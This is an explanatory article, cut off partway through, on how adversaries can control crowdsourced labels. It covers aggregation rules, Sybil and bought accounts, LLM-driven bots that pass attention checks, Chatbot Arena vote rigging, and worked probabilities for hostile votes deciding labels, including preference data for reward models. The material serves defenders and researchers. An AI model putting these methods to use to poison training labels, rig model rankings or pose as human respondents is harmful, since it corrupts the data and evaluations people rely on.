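# Manipulating crowdsourced label aggregation: how an adversary can control the labels a crowd's votes produce, and what limits it

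## How crowd labels are collected and combined

Crowdsourced label aggregation means asking several people the same question about a piece of data and combining their answers into one label. Supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples marked with the right answer, needs many such labels, such as whether a review is favourable, whether two listings describe the same product, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Experts are slow and expensive, so the party that wants the labels, called the requester, often buys them from a crowd of strangers through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd members make mistakes, but combining several answers to each question removes many of these errors. However, anyone who supplies some of the answers, including an outsider, can influence the labels and any model trained on them. How much influence they have depends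 first of all on the rule used to combine the answers.

### From items to final labels

The requester posts a set of items to label. The platform assigns them to annotators (people or accounts) or lets annotators choose which to label. A vote is the label one annotator gives one item, and the number of votes per item is the redundancy. An aggregation rule turns the votes on an item into its final label. The final labels go to training, usually without the individual votes.

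Godefroy's *On the viability of crowdsourcing NLP annotations in healthcare* describes an ordinary run of this pipeline. He posted 10,000 sentences from drug labels on the platform Figure Eight and asked annotators to mark every mention of a disease. An in-house expert had already labelled 50 sentences to serve as gold questions, which are items whose right label the requester knows. He required no qualifications, and within a few days 451 people from 45 countries had finished the job. The gold questions exposed some annotators who had selected no text and others who had apparently run the whole page through a translator and answered in another language. But most of the sentences had no known right answer to check against. This is normal in crowd labelling, so the rules below have to work mostly or entirely from the votes.

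### Majority vote and weighted vote

Majority vote gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. If every annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, three votes produce the right label 78% of the time and five votes 84%. The rule needs no training data, and anyone can check its output by counting. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines the votes of eleven language models, gives roughly these reasons for choosing majority vote, and adds that in earlier studies it beat more elaborate models for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The AI-CROWD protocol breaks ties in alphabetical order, which can help an adversary whose preferred label comes early in the alphabet.

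When all annotators are equally accurate, counting them equally is the best anyone can do, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves. When they are not, a weighted vote does better: each annotator's vote counts for an amount that depends on accuracy, and the label with the larger total wins. For two possible labels, the standard weight of an annotator with accuracy a is the log-odds of being right:

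w = ln(a / (1 − a))

An annotator with accuracy 0.95 gets a weight of ln(19) = 2.94, and one with accuracy 0.7 gets ln(2.33) = 0.85. One annotator at 0.95 therefore outweighs three at 0.7 (total weight 2.54) but not four (3.39). An annotator who guesses at random has accuracy 0.5 and gets a weight of zero. One who is right 5% of the time gets −2.94, because their vote is good evidence for the opposite label.

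The weight comes from Bayes' theorem. Each vote multiplies the odds of the label it supports by a/(1 − a), and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the conditions under which the resulting rule makes the fewest possible errors, a result they credit to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The requester must know the accuracies, the two labels must be equally common beforehand (though unequal frequencies are easy to correct for), and the annotators must err independently, meaning that once the right label is fixed, one annotator's mistake does not change the chance that another is mistaken. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive. Under all three conditions, they show that the chance of a wrong final label is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum over annotators of (a − ½)·w. An annotator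 at 0.95 adds 1.32 to Φ and one at 0.7 adds 0.17, so by this measure one annotator at 0.95 is worth nearly eight at 0.7.

The best final label for the same set of votes can change depending on whether the annotators err independently. Suppose an annotator with accuracy 0.95 votes for one label and four annotators with accuracy 0.7 vote for the other. If the four erred independently, their label is right with probability 0.61. If three of them copied the fourth, their votes carry only as much evidence as one vote, and the lone annotator's label is right with probability 0.89.

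Human annotators make the same errors when an item is misleading or when they take the same shortcuts. Singer, Arab and colleagues report in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) that language models are increasingly common as annotators. These models share more errors than humans do, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to their common pretraining data, model families and later training as reasons. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark for accounting rules, Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that correlated errors can flip the optimal label, much as in the example above. Most aggregation rules in use still assume that annotators' errors are independent, but *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence directly.

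The formula also requires the requester to know each annotator's accuracy. A requester can estimate this as the share of gold questions the annotator answered correctly, but an annotator who gets all ten out of ten right then has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which cannot exceed 0.5. This cap prevents the rule from relying heavily on a single excellent annotator, but it also seems to prevent a single impostor from gaining control through a huge weight. Annotators can try to raise any estimated weight, as a later section discusses.

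### The Dawid-Skene procedure

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records in which several observers record the same fact, some make mistakes, and nobody knows the true answer. Its model estimates the true labels and each observer's error rates together, using only the votes. It remains the reference point for most of the crowdsourcing literature.

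With two labels, 0 and 1, each annotator has two parameters. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) writes α for the probability that an annotator votes 1 on an item whose true label is 1, and β for the probability that they vote 0 on an item whose true label is 0. One more parameter, p, is the share of items whose true label is 1. The procedure alternates between two steps.

- **Estimating the labels.** Hold the parameters fixed. For each item, start from p and multiply by α for every annotator who voted 1 and by 1 − α for every annotator who voted 0. Call the result S₁. Then start from 1 − p and multiply by β for every vote of 0 and by 1 − β for every vote of 1. Call this S₀. The probability that the item's true label is 1 is S₁ / (S₁ + S₀).
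- **Re-estimating the annotators.** Hold those probabilities fixed and treat them as fractional labels, so that an item at 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a 1 and 0.2 of a 0. An annotator's α is then the share of all the "1" mass among the items they labelled on which they voted 1, and β is the matching share for 0. The new p is the average probability over all items.

The two steps repeat until the values stop changing, and items with a value above 0.5 receive the final label 1. This procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities.

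In an example of one round, four annotators, A to D, vote on five items. Each item's vote shares serve as the first guess at its label.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Vote share for 1 | Probability of 1 after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

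The vote shares add up to 2.5, so p = 2.5/5 = 0.5. Annotator A voted 1 on items 1, 3 and 5, which carry 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.0 of that 2.5, so α = 0.8. A voted 0 on items 2 and 4, which carry 1.5 of the 2.5 units of "0", so β = 0.6. B cast the same votes, so B has the same α and β. C voted 1 on items 1 and 4, which carry 1.0 of the 2.5 units of "1", so α = 0.4. C's 0 votes carry 1.5 of the 2.5 units of "0", so β = 0.6. D has the same α and β as C.

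The next step is to re-estimate the labels. A vote of 1 from A is twice as likely on a true 1 as on a true 0 (0.8 against 0.4). A vote of 1 from C is equally likely either way (0.4 against 0.4), and so is a vote of 0 (0.6 against 0.6). After one round, votes from C and D no longer affect the labels. Item 5, which majority vote left tied, now has odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 in favour of label 1, a probability of 0.8. A second round raises that probability to 0.96, and by then a vote of 1 from C or D counts as slight evidence for 0.

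The procedure can also overturn a majority. In Godefroy's own four-annotator example, it correctly chooses one annotator's label over the label two others gave, because that annotator had the best estimated record.

A and B gained weight because they agreed with each other and with the early vote shares, not because of any evidence from outside the table. The votes would fit equally well if every final label were reversed and A and B were usually wrong. Only the starting point ruled this out. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) split the annotators into three groups and explicitly assume that, in each group, annotators are on average more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. They also warn that different starting points can lead the procedure to different answers, none of which is guaranteed to be the best fit. They therefore compute a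 better starting point from how the three groups' votes vary together, after which even one round of EM is close to the best achievable accuracy.

### One formula for four rules

*Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) writes the common aggregation rules in a single form to study attacks on a platform whose rule the attacker does not know. In this form, each annotator j has a matrix Wⱼ, whose entry in row k and column h is the amount that a vote for label h adds to the score of label k. The score of label k is the sum of these amounts over everyone who voted on the item, plus a constant for that label. The label with the highest score wins.

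| Rule | Annotator's matrix (two labels) | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| Weighted vote | the annotator's weight on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| ZenCrowd | ln a on the diagonal, ln(1 − a) elsewhere | 0 |
| Dawid-Skene | logarithm of each entry in the annotator's table of error rates | logarithm of the label's overall share |

ZenCrowd simplifies Dawid-Skene by giving each annotator one accuracy, a, instead of two error rates. Each vote adds ln a to the score of the label voted for and ln(1 − a) to the score of the other. The difference is ln(a/(1 − a)), so ZenCrowd is the log-odds vote with accuracies estimated from the votes. In the worked example, C's votes raised both scores equally because the two rows of C's matrix are identical, so they did not affect which label won.

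Anyone judging a pipeline can use this form to see how much a vote moves the label. Under each rule, the amount is the difference between two entries in one column of a matrix. That difference is fixed in advance under majority vote, but under ZenCrowd and Dawid-Skene it depends on the annotator's other votes and on everyone else's.

### Hard and soft labels

So far each item has ended with a single label, called a hard label. Most rules first compute a probability for each possible label. Singer and colleagues define aggregation in general as a function from votes to such a distribution, with the most probable label as the hard label. Under majority vote the probabilities are the vote shares, and under Dawid-Skene they are the probabilities from the last round. A requester can train a model directly on these probabilities, called soft labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic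 Alignment* (2025) does this for preferences between chatbot answers, using the fraction of annotators who preferred each answer, which keeps real differences of taste in the data.

The two kinds of soft label can give different values for the same votes. Suppose five independent annotators, each with accuracy 0.7, split four to one. The vote share is 0.8, but the probability that the four are right is 0.93. Singer and colleagues compared both kinds of label with actual accuracy on 39 datasets of human votes and found that vote shares generally understate accuracy and Dawid-Skene probabilities generally overstate it. On one set of 800 items with ten human votes each, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.9 percentage points for majority vote and 6.8 for Dawid-Skene. When language models voted on the same items, the gap was 1.5 points for majority vote and 8.9 for Dawid-Skene.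 Errors that the models share would produce this reversal, since Dawid-Skene treats each agreeing vote as independent evidence.

Tousi and DeSouza (2026) met a related problem outside crowdsourcing in *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation*. Their annotators are sixteen small programs that vote on whether a quantum computer misread a bit, and the soft labels built from these votes train another model. Dawid-Skene estimates how common errors are from the same votes, so when the programs collectively report too many errors, its probabilities are off no matter how well the fit converges. They corrected the probabilities with a small set of items whose true labels they knew.

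The choice between hard and soft labels changes what counts as success for an adversary. If an adversary controls one of five votes on an item and votes against the other four, which all agree, the hard label stays the same but its vote share falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

### How many votes real pipelines collect

Researchers test aggregation rules on datasets that vary in how many votes each item receives. Of the 39 human datasets that Singer and colleagues used, 19 have at least ten votes per item on average. Chen and colleagues use four datasets: 8,315 pairs of product listings with 3 votes each, 462 questions about the order of events and 800 about whether one sentence follows from another, with 10 votes each, and 1,000 company reviews with 20 votes each. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) appears to use the first and last of these under other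 names, and reports that ordinary annotators have an average accuracy of about 0.79 in both. The crowds are small; in the reviews dataset, 85 people cast 20,000 votes, about 235 each, so the average account votes on nearly a quarter of the items.

Preference data for language models often has far less redundancy. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, and the choices are used to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, two from experts and two from ordinary crowd annotators. It keeps one of the four at random to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses one dataset in which most comparisons had a single annotator and another in which they had three to five. These papers describe particular datasets and do not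 survey the industry, and companies may well collect more than they publish.

Some projects collect more labels per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers to study how opinions vary. *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair of images in most of its data and trained only on pairs where agreement was very high.

When each item gets only one vote, that vote is the final label, so whoever casts it decides the label. Dawid-Skene cannot help, because it judges annotators by how they agree on shared items. Any protection has to come from gold questions or from the many other comparisons on which the reward model trains. Single honest votes are also noisy, so a wrong vote does not stand out. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices,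 and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. That is about what one would expect if people gave their usual answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), ignoring ties and differences between items.

### Careless, biased and hostile annotators

Careless annotators answer without looking, or look too quickly. Dawid-Skene handles them well, even when they are the majority. Suppose six annotators out of ten vote 1 on everything, the other four are always right, and half the items are truly 0. Majority vote returns 1 every time. One round of Dawid-Skene, started from the vote shares, recovers every label, because annotators who always vote 1 provide no evidence about which items are truly 1. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves a similar but more general result. When most annotators are spammers, majority vote can stay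 wrong however many votes are collected, while the error of Dawid-Skene shrinks exponentially.

Biased annotators err in one direction. Someone who flags nearly everything as toxic might have α = 0.99 and β = 0.5. Their "toxic" vote is weak evidence because it is only about twice as likely on a toxic text as on a harmless one. Their "harmless" vote should count heavily because it is 50 times as likely on a harmless text as on a toxic one. A single accuracy cannot capture this difference, but separate error rates for each label can.

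Hostile annotators choose their votes to produce a particular result. Tahmasebian and colleagues distinguish them from unreliable annotators, who have neither intention nor strategy. The distinction matters because Dawid-Skene assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item with the same true label, and that annotators err independently. Carelessness and bias mostly fit the first assumption. A hostile annotator can violate it by voting correctly on most items and wrongly on a chosen few, and a party with several accounts violates the independence assumption by making them vote together.

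Miao and colleagues point out that if a few accounts vote against the obvious answer every time, Dawid-Skene gives them low reliability and they make no difference to the labels. In their own attack, the accounts agree with everyone else wherever the outcome is already settled. A later section examines what the attacker gains from this.

The number of bad annotators also matters. If the six annotators from the example above vote for the wrong label on every item, Dawid-Skene, started from the vote shares, estimates that those six are reliable and the other four are nearly always mistaken, and every final label is wrong. A milder version of this can happen without malice. Godefroy's annotators tended to miss the same disease mentions, probably because skimming pays better than reading, and he warns that a large group with a shared error would look reliable and could outweigh a smaller, better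 one. He sees this as a weakness of any method that uses only votes, and recommends having experts review at least some of the work.

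## How an adversary comes to hold votes

To corrupt a final label, an adversary needs either hostile votes (votes whose content it chooses, no matter who casts them) or access to the label after aggregation. The usual routes differ in how much the adversary controls and how much it can see.

### Routes of access

| Route | What the adversary controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil accounts (several accounts run by one party that look like different people) | Every vote the accounts cast | The items those accounts receive |
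| Recruited or bribed annotators | The single votes they agree to sell | Whatever they pass on |
| Rented, bought or stolen accounts | Every later vote, plus the account's existing record | The account's items, perhaps its past votes |
| Insider at a labelling vendor | Depending on the job, who gets which item, or the stored labels | Possibly all votes, the aggregation rule and annotators' ratings |
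| Compromised labelling tool | Votes as the tool records them, or the stored labels | Whatever passes through the tool |

Research on attacks mostly skips the question of how the adversary gets its votes. Tahmasebian and colleagues assume that the adversary has already created or compromised several accounts. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) let the adversary add accounts to the crowd, which they consider more realistic than altering honest annotators' data. They mention bribery, hacked computers and stolen credentials only as ways to learn how honest annotators voted.

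A new Sybil account has to pass the platform's identity checks and starts with no record. A bought or rented account has already passed them and may have a good record, which helps the adversary if the aggregation rule gives accurate annotators more weight. Bribed annotators are real people with established records, but the adversary has to trust them to vote as agreed, and any of them could report the offer.

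Someone who can edit stored final labels doesn't need to win a vote, so collecting more votes per item gives no protection. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an adversary who can only change existing labels. The adversary can reach a share k of the labels and change a share b of those, so it corrupts at most kb of all labels. Reaching half the labels and changing a tenth of them gives 5%, as does reaching a twentieth and changing them all. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi find that wider access can do more damage than a larger budget for changes, presumably because the adversary has more labels to pick from. Their adversary also watches the model as it trains, which someone with access to stored labels may not be able to do.

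Vendors sometimes leave project material exposed. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, describes how Scale AI, a large labelling company, left confidential training materials in publicly accessible documents, some of which outsiders could edit. These materials could show an outsider how a project works, but they do not by themselves give access to stored labels.

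### Four questions about an adversary

The answers to four questions largely determine what an attack can do.

1. **What does it want?** It may want as many wrong labels as possible, or wrong labels on chosen items only. An adversary of the first kind often doesn't know the right labels either. The optimised attacks that Tahmasebian and colleagues review therefore try to change as many final labels as possible from what they would have been without the attack.
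2. **What does it know?** In a black-box attack it sees only its own items. In a white-box attack it knows the aggregation rule and everyone else's votes, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Fang and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with the example of weather stations that upload their readings to a shared site, where every contributor can see the others' values. Paid labelling platforms usually show annotators much less, so an adversary with full knowledge there would probably need inside help.
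3. **Can it choose its items?** If annotators pick their own work, the adversary can go straight to the items it cares about. If the platform assigns items at random, as Tahmasebian and colleagues assume, it has to wait for them to come up.
4. **How many votes does it hold?** Studies often express this as a share of accounts, and Tahmasebian and colleagues test shares from 10% to 60%. In a small crowd this can be very few accounts. One crowd that Fang and colleagues attack has 38 annotators, so four extra accounts make up about a tenth of the enlarged crowd. But an account only affects an item directly if it votes on it.

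### Vote rigging on a model-comparison site

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models using visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes are not training labels, but members of the public cast them, and two studies have measured how many an adversary would need to manipulate the ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an adversary who wants to move one model up or down the ranking and cannot choose which models it is shown. A simple classifier, trained on samples of the models' answers, could recognise most target models with more than 95% accuracy. The simulated adversary votes only when it thinks the target is present. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the adversary had to submit about 45,000 prompts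 to cast them, because the target was absent most of the time. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an adversary can promote a model without waiting for it to appear in a pair. The site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. An adversary that can recognise every model can therefore use every pair it sees. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In one demonstration this strategy raised a small model 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. Min and colleagues count every pair shown as a vote, so their hundreds of votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of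 prompts in the other study, not with its 696 votes. The comparison is rough because the two studies promoted different models, but Min and colleagues also found that using every pair had a large advantage when they tested both strategies themselves.

In labelling, too, votes on one item can affect others. Dawid-Skene uses votes across items to estimate each annotator's reliability, and a reward model learns from all its comparisons together. An adversary who can't vote on an item may therefore still be able to influence what a model learns about it.

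Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024, before publishing, and kept their experiments off the live site. In a statement printed in the first study, the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already had bot protection and limits on how fast visitors could vote, and were adding logins.

### Fraud on labelling platforms

AlgorithmWatch's investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for labelling and survey platforms. The most commonly traded accounts were for Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Outlier pays people according to where they live, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. The worker may buy the account, or rent it and split the pay with its owner. One worker in Kenya said the Canadian owner of his account gave him 50%.

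One group where people traded accounts had about 1,000 members, and a man recruiting there claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day. Another man, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These are the traders' own claims, and some traders are swindlers. The reporters paid one $100 for an account they never received. The advertised prices, $25 for access to an Indian account and $70 for one offered as European, are therefore weak evidence of what a working account costs. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Briefly's news summary *AI training is booming* counts at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts, about 40 of which Facebook had removed.

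The trade in accounts means that a requester can't assume each account belongs to a different person. One person may use several accounts, or several people may share one. Five votes from five accounts could all come from one person and repeat that person's mistakes.

Verified accounts can also produce bad work. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded a Scale AI programme with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated text, Futurism reports, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc.* magazine. The programme trained Google's AI systems and was supposed to employ experts.

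### Language models that answer as people

The account holder might also hand the work to a program. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that Westwood built to complete online surveys using a language model. It takes on an invented age, education and income, keeps track of its earlier answers and imitates human behaviour on the page. Westwood gave it each of 20 standard attention checks (simple questions meant to catch careless people and bots) 300 times. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. Easy gold questions would probably not stop it either.

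When Westwood added one sentence telling the program never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share of runs in which it named China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. That is roughly 0.6% to 3% of the average sample of about 1,600 respondents. However, the polls were very close, and each asked everyone the same question, whereas an adversary in labelling needs votes on each item it wants to change. Westwood also notes that an attacker would have to obtain accounts and that the polling company would have to select them.

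Westwood's experiments show what a program can do, but not how often people use one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, therefore thinks the flagged responses came mostly from older scripted bots. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, argue that Westwood overstates the threat.

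Prolific has a financial interest in this result, and Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test Prolific's tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had completed. That is good evidence against widespread use of ordinary chatbots, but weaker evidence about an adversary who uses a program built to avoid detection on a few dozen accounts.

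### Whether anyone has poisoned labels this way

The account traders and the contributors who submitted gibberish wanted to be paid and had no apparent interest in which labels came out wrong. The rigged rankings and manipulated polls were deliberate, but researchers produced them in simulations and controlled tests. None of the works discussed here reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning training labels through hostile votes. Such an attack could have gone undetected or unreported, since a requester who keeps only the final labels can't check for suspicious voting later, and a company that found some might not announce it.

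If people can work through false accounts for months to earn money, an adversary could probably use similar accounts to manipulate labels.

### Votes that depend on the same model

Annotators who consult the same language model tend to make the same errors, even if they don't coordinate. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. The same problem arises when a requester replaces the crowd with a panel of model judges built on one base model.

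A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. Let n be the number of votes and r the correlation between any two annotators' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of independent votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five votes with a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of votes at that correlation is worth more than 2. Five Sybil accounts that always vote together have r = 1, so they provide only as much evidence as one vote, but majority vote counts them as five.

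The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, but a correlation of r between votes makes the result 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. The formula is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right. If five annotators with accuracy 0.7 all copy one answer on half the items and vote independently on the rest, r is 0.5 and majority vote is right 77% of the time. That is nearly as good as three independent votes (78%), and better than the formula's figure of 1.7 independent votes suggests.

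The size of r depends on how many people consult the model. Suppose each annotator independently consults it with probability q and copies its answer, and the model is as accurate as the annotators are on their own. Two annotators' errors are then correlated only when both consulted it, so r = q². If q were 0.343, the survey figure, r would be about 0.12 and five votes would be equivalent to 3.4 independent ones. Reaching r = 0.5 would take a q of about 0.71. The 3.4 is only an illustration, because the survey figure may not apply to labelling and people use different models. For a panel of judges built on one model, r could be much closer to 1, since every vote comes from that model.

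When many annotators use the same model to judge items, whoever influences that model influences all of their votes. This could be the company that provides the model, or someone who tampers with its training data or with the text it reads when judging an item. The adversary needs no accounts, and identity checks don't help because the annotators are who they claim to be. If the adversary can limit its influence to certain items, it can target them without controlling how the platform assigns work.

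## The chance that controlled votes decide one label

When five annotators vote on an item and the majority decides its label, an adversary that controls three of the votes decides the label. With only one or two votes, it also needs some honest annotators to make a mistake, and it usually can't tell in advance whether they will. The control probability is the chance that the final label is the one the adversary wants.

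### Counting honest errors

Take one item with two possible labels and an odd number of votes, n. The adversary casts m of them, all for the wrong label. Each of the other n − m annotators is right with probability p, and they err independently. Majority vote produces the wrong label when

honest errors + m > n/2

The adversary therefore needs at least k = (n + 1)/2 − m honest errors. Their number follows a binomial distribution, so the control probability is

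C = Σ (n − m choose j) · (1 − p)^j · p^(n − m − j), summed from j = k to n − m

When each honest annotator is right with probability p = 0.8, an adversary with one hostile vote out of three has k = 1 and wins unless both honest annotators are right, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With two hostile votes out of five, it wins unless all three honest annotators are right, so its chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

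| Votes on the item (p = 0.8) | No hostile votes | 1 hostile | 2 hostile | 3 hostile | 4 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | | | |
| 3 | 10.4% | 36% | 100% | | |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 100% | |
| 7 | 3.3% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 59.0% | 100% |

The "no hostile votes" column is the crowd's own error rate. The label is wrong 36% of the time when an adversary controls one of three votes and 10.4% of the time when it controls none, so the hostile vote adds 25.6 percentage points.

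That column illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the accuracy of a majority of independent voters rises with their number and approaches certainty, provided each is right more than half the time. If a fixed share s of the votes is hostile, more votes help only when p(1 − s) exceeds one half, so s must stay below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.8 the limit is 37.5%. When 20% of the votes are hostile, going from 5 votes to 25 cuts the control probability from 18.1% to 3.2%. When 40% are hostile, the same increase raises it from 48.8% to 60.2%. Adding votes from the same compromised crowd can therefore make control more likely.

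The table assumes that hostile votes take slots that honest votes would have filled, as happens when the requester collects a fixed number per item. If the adversary can only add votes to the honest ones, it needs more of them for the same control. Adding two hostile votes to three honest ones makes five votes, so the control probability is 48.8%, compared with 100% if the hostile votes replace two of the three. Adding one gives 29.6% if a coin toss settles ties. To be certain of winning against n honest votes, the adversary must add n + 1 votes, but it needs only (n + 1)/2 if it can replace honest ones.

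### Pivotal votes and voting power

A vote is pivotal when the other votes are tied, so that it decides the label. Suppose the adversary replaces one honest annotator. The label changes only if that vote is pivotal and the honest annotator would have been right. The increase in the control probability is therefore

(chance that the other n − 1 votes tie) × p

With three votes, the other two split with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so replacing an honest annotator with a hostile one adds 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256, the 25.6 points above. A careless annotator who guesses at random adds only 0.32 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.096, or 9.6 points, because a guesser is still right half the time.

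Political scientists use the chance of being pivotal to measure voting power. According to *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, Lionel Penrose first defined voting power this way in 1946, as the probability of being able to influence a decision either way. John Banzhaf later arrived at essentially the same measure, now usually called the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. In *Designing Stable Elections*, Heilman (2020) calls the same quantity a voter's influence and shows that under majority vote it is close to √(2/(πn)) when n is large.

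Honest annotators are usually right more than half the time, so ties are rarer than this measure assumes. With three votes, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 50%, but the actual chance of being pivotal is 32% when each honest annotator is right with probability p = 0.8. With five votes the figures are 37.5% and 15.4%, and with 21 votes they are 17.6% and 0.2%. Kaniovski (2007) derives the size of this error in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*. For an odd number of independent voters with the same leaning, the measure is always too high unless each voter is equally likely to vote either way. He concludes that it is useful for judging the rules of a voting body, but not for forecasting how often a voter will be decisive. In labelling, the measure is a reasonable estimate of a single hostile vote's power on the hardest items, where honest annotators are equally likely to choose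 either label, but it is far too high for most others.

Suppose an adversary can change k votes after everyone has voted. Heilman also proves that, among all rules that let each of two options win in half the possible combinations of votes, majority vote has the fewest combinations in which the adversary can change the result. The proof counts all combinations equally, so it does not show that majority vote is safest when honest annotators are mostly right or when the requester knows who is more accurate. Heilman says it is unclear whether the argument extends to more than two options.

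### Why each additional vote is worth more

A hostile vote makes a tie among the remaining votes more likely, which makes the next hostile vote more valuable. With five votes and p = 0.8, the first hostile vote adds 12.3 percentage points, the second 30.7 and the third 51.2. With seven votes, the gains are 6.6, 16.4, 32.8 and 41.0 points. These increasing returns affect how an adversary would spread its votes over many items, which is covered in a later section.

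The hostile vote that completes a majority can add less than the one before it. With eleven votes, the fifth hostile vote adds 31.5 points and the sixth, which completes the majority, adds 26.2. With five hostile votes, the adversary needs only one error from the six honest annotators, so it would probably win without a sixth. At this accuracy, the gains keep rising up to a majority only with seven votes or fewer. With nine, the last two gains are equal.

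All these figures assume that the adversary votes without seeing the other votes. If it can see them, it knows whether it will win. For example, one hostile vote is certain to decide an item if the other four votes are split two to two, but will fail if they are split three to one against it. Seeing the votes does not change the adversary's average success rate if it votes on every item, but if it can choose its items, it can limit its votes to those it will win.

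### Votes with fixed weights

Suppose the requester has already fixed log-odds weights, and a hostile annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 votes against three honest annotators with accuracy 0.7. The hostile vote has a weight of 2.94 and the three honest votes have a combined weight of 2.54, so the hostile annotator decides the label even when all three honest annotators are right.

Four honest annotators outvote the hostile one only if all four are right. If one errs, the right label has a weight of 2.54 and the wrong one 3.79. All four are right with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the hostile annotator wins 76% of the time.

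Adding a fifth honest annotator slightly raises the hostile annotator's chance of winning, to 83%. The hostile vote is worth about 3.5 ordinary ones (2.94/0.85), so the right label needs a lead of at least four among the honest votes. Five votes can't produce a lead of exactly four, so all five honest annotators have to be right. With six, the right label still wins if one of them is wrong, and the hostile annotator's chance falls to 58%.

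Despite this risk, weights are useful when accuracies differ. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the example of five independent people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than simply following one of the two best members (90%). Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 92.7%. The same group shows what happens when an adversary takes over one member's vote and the weights stay as they were:

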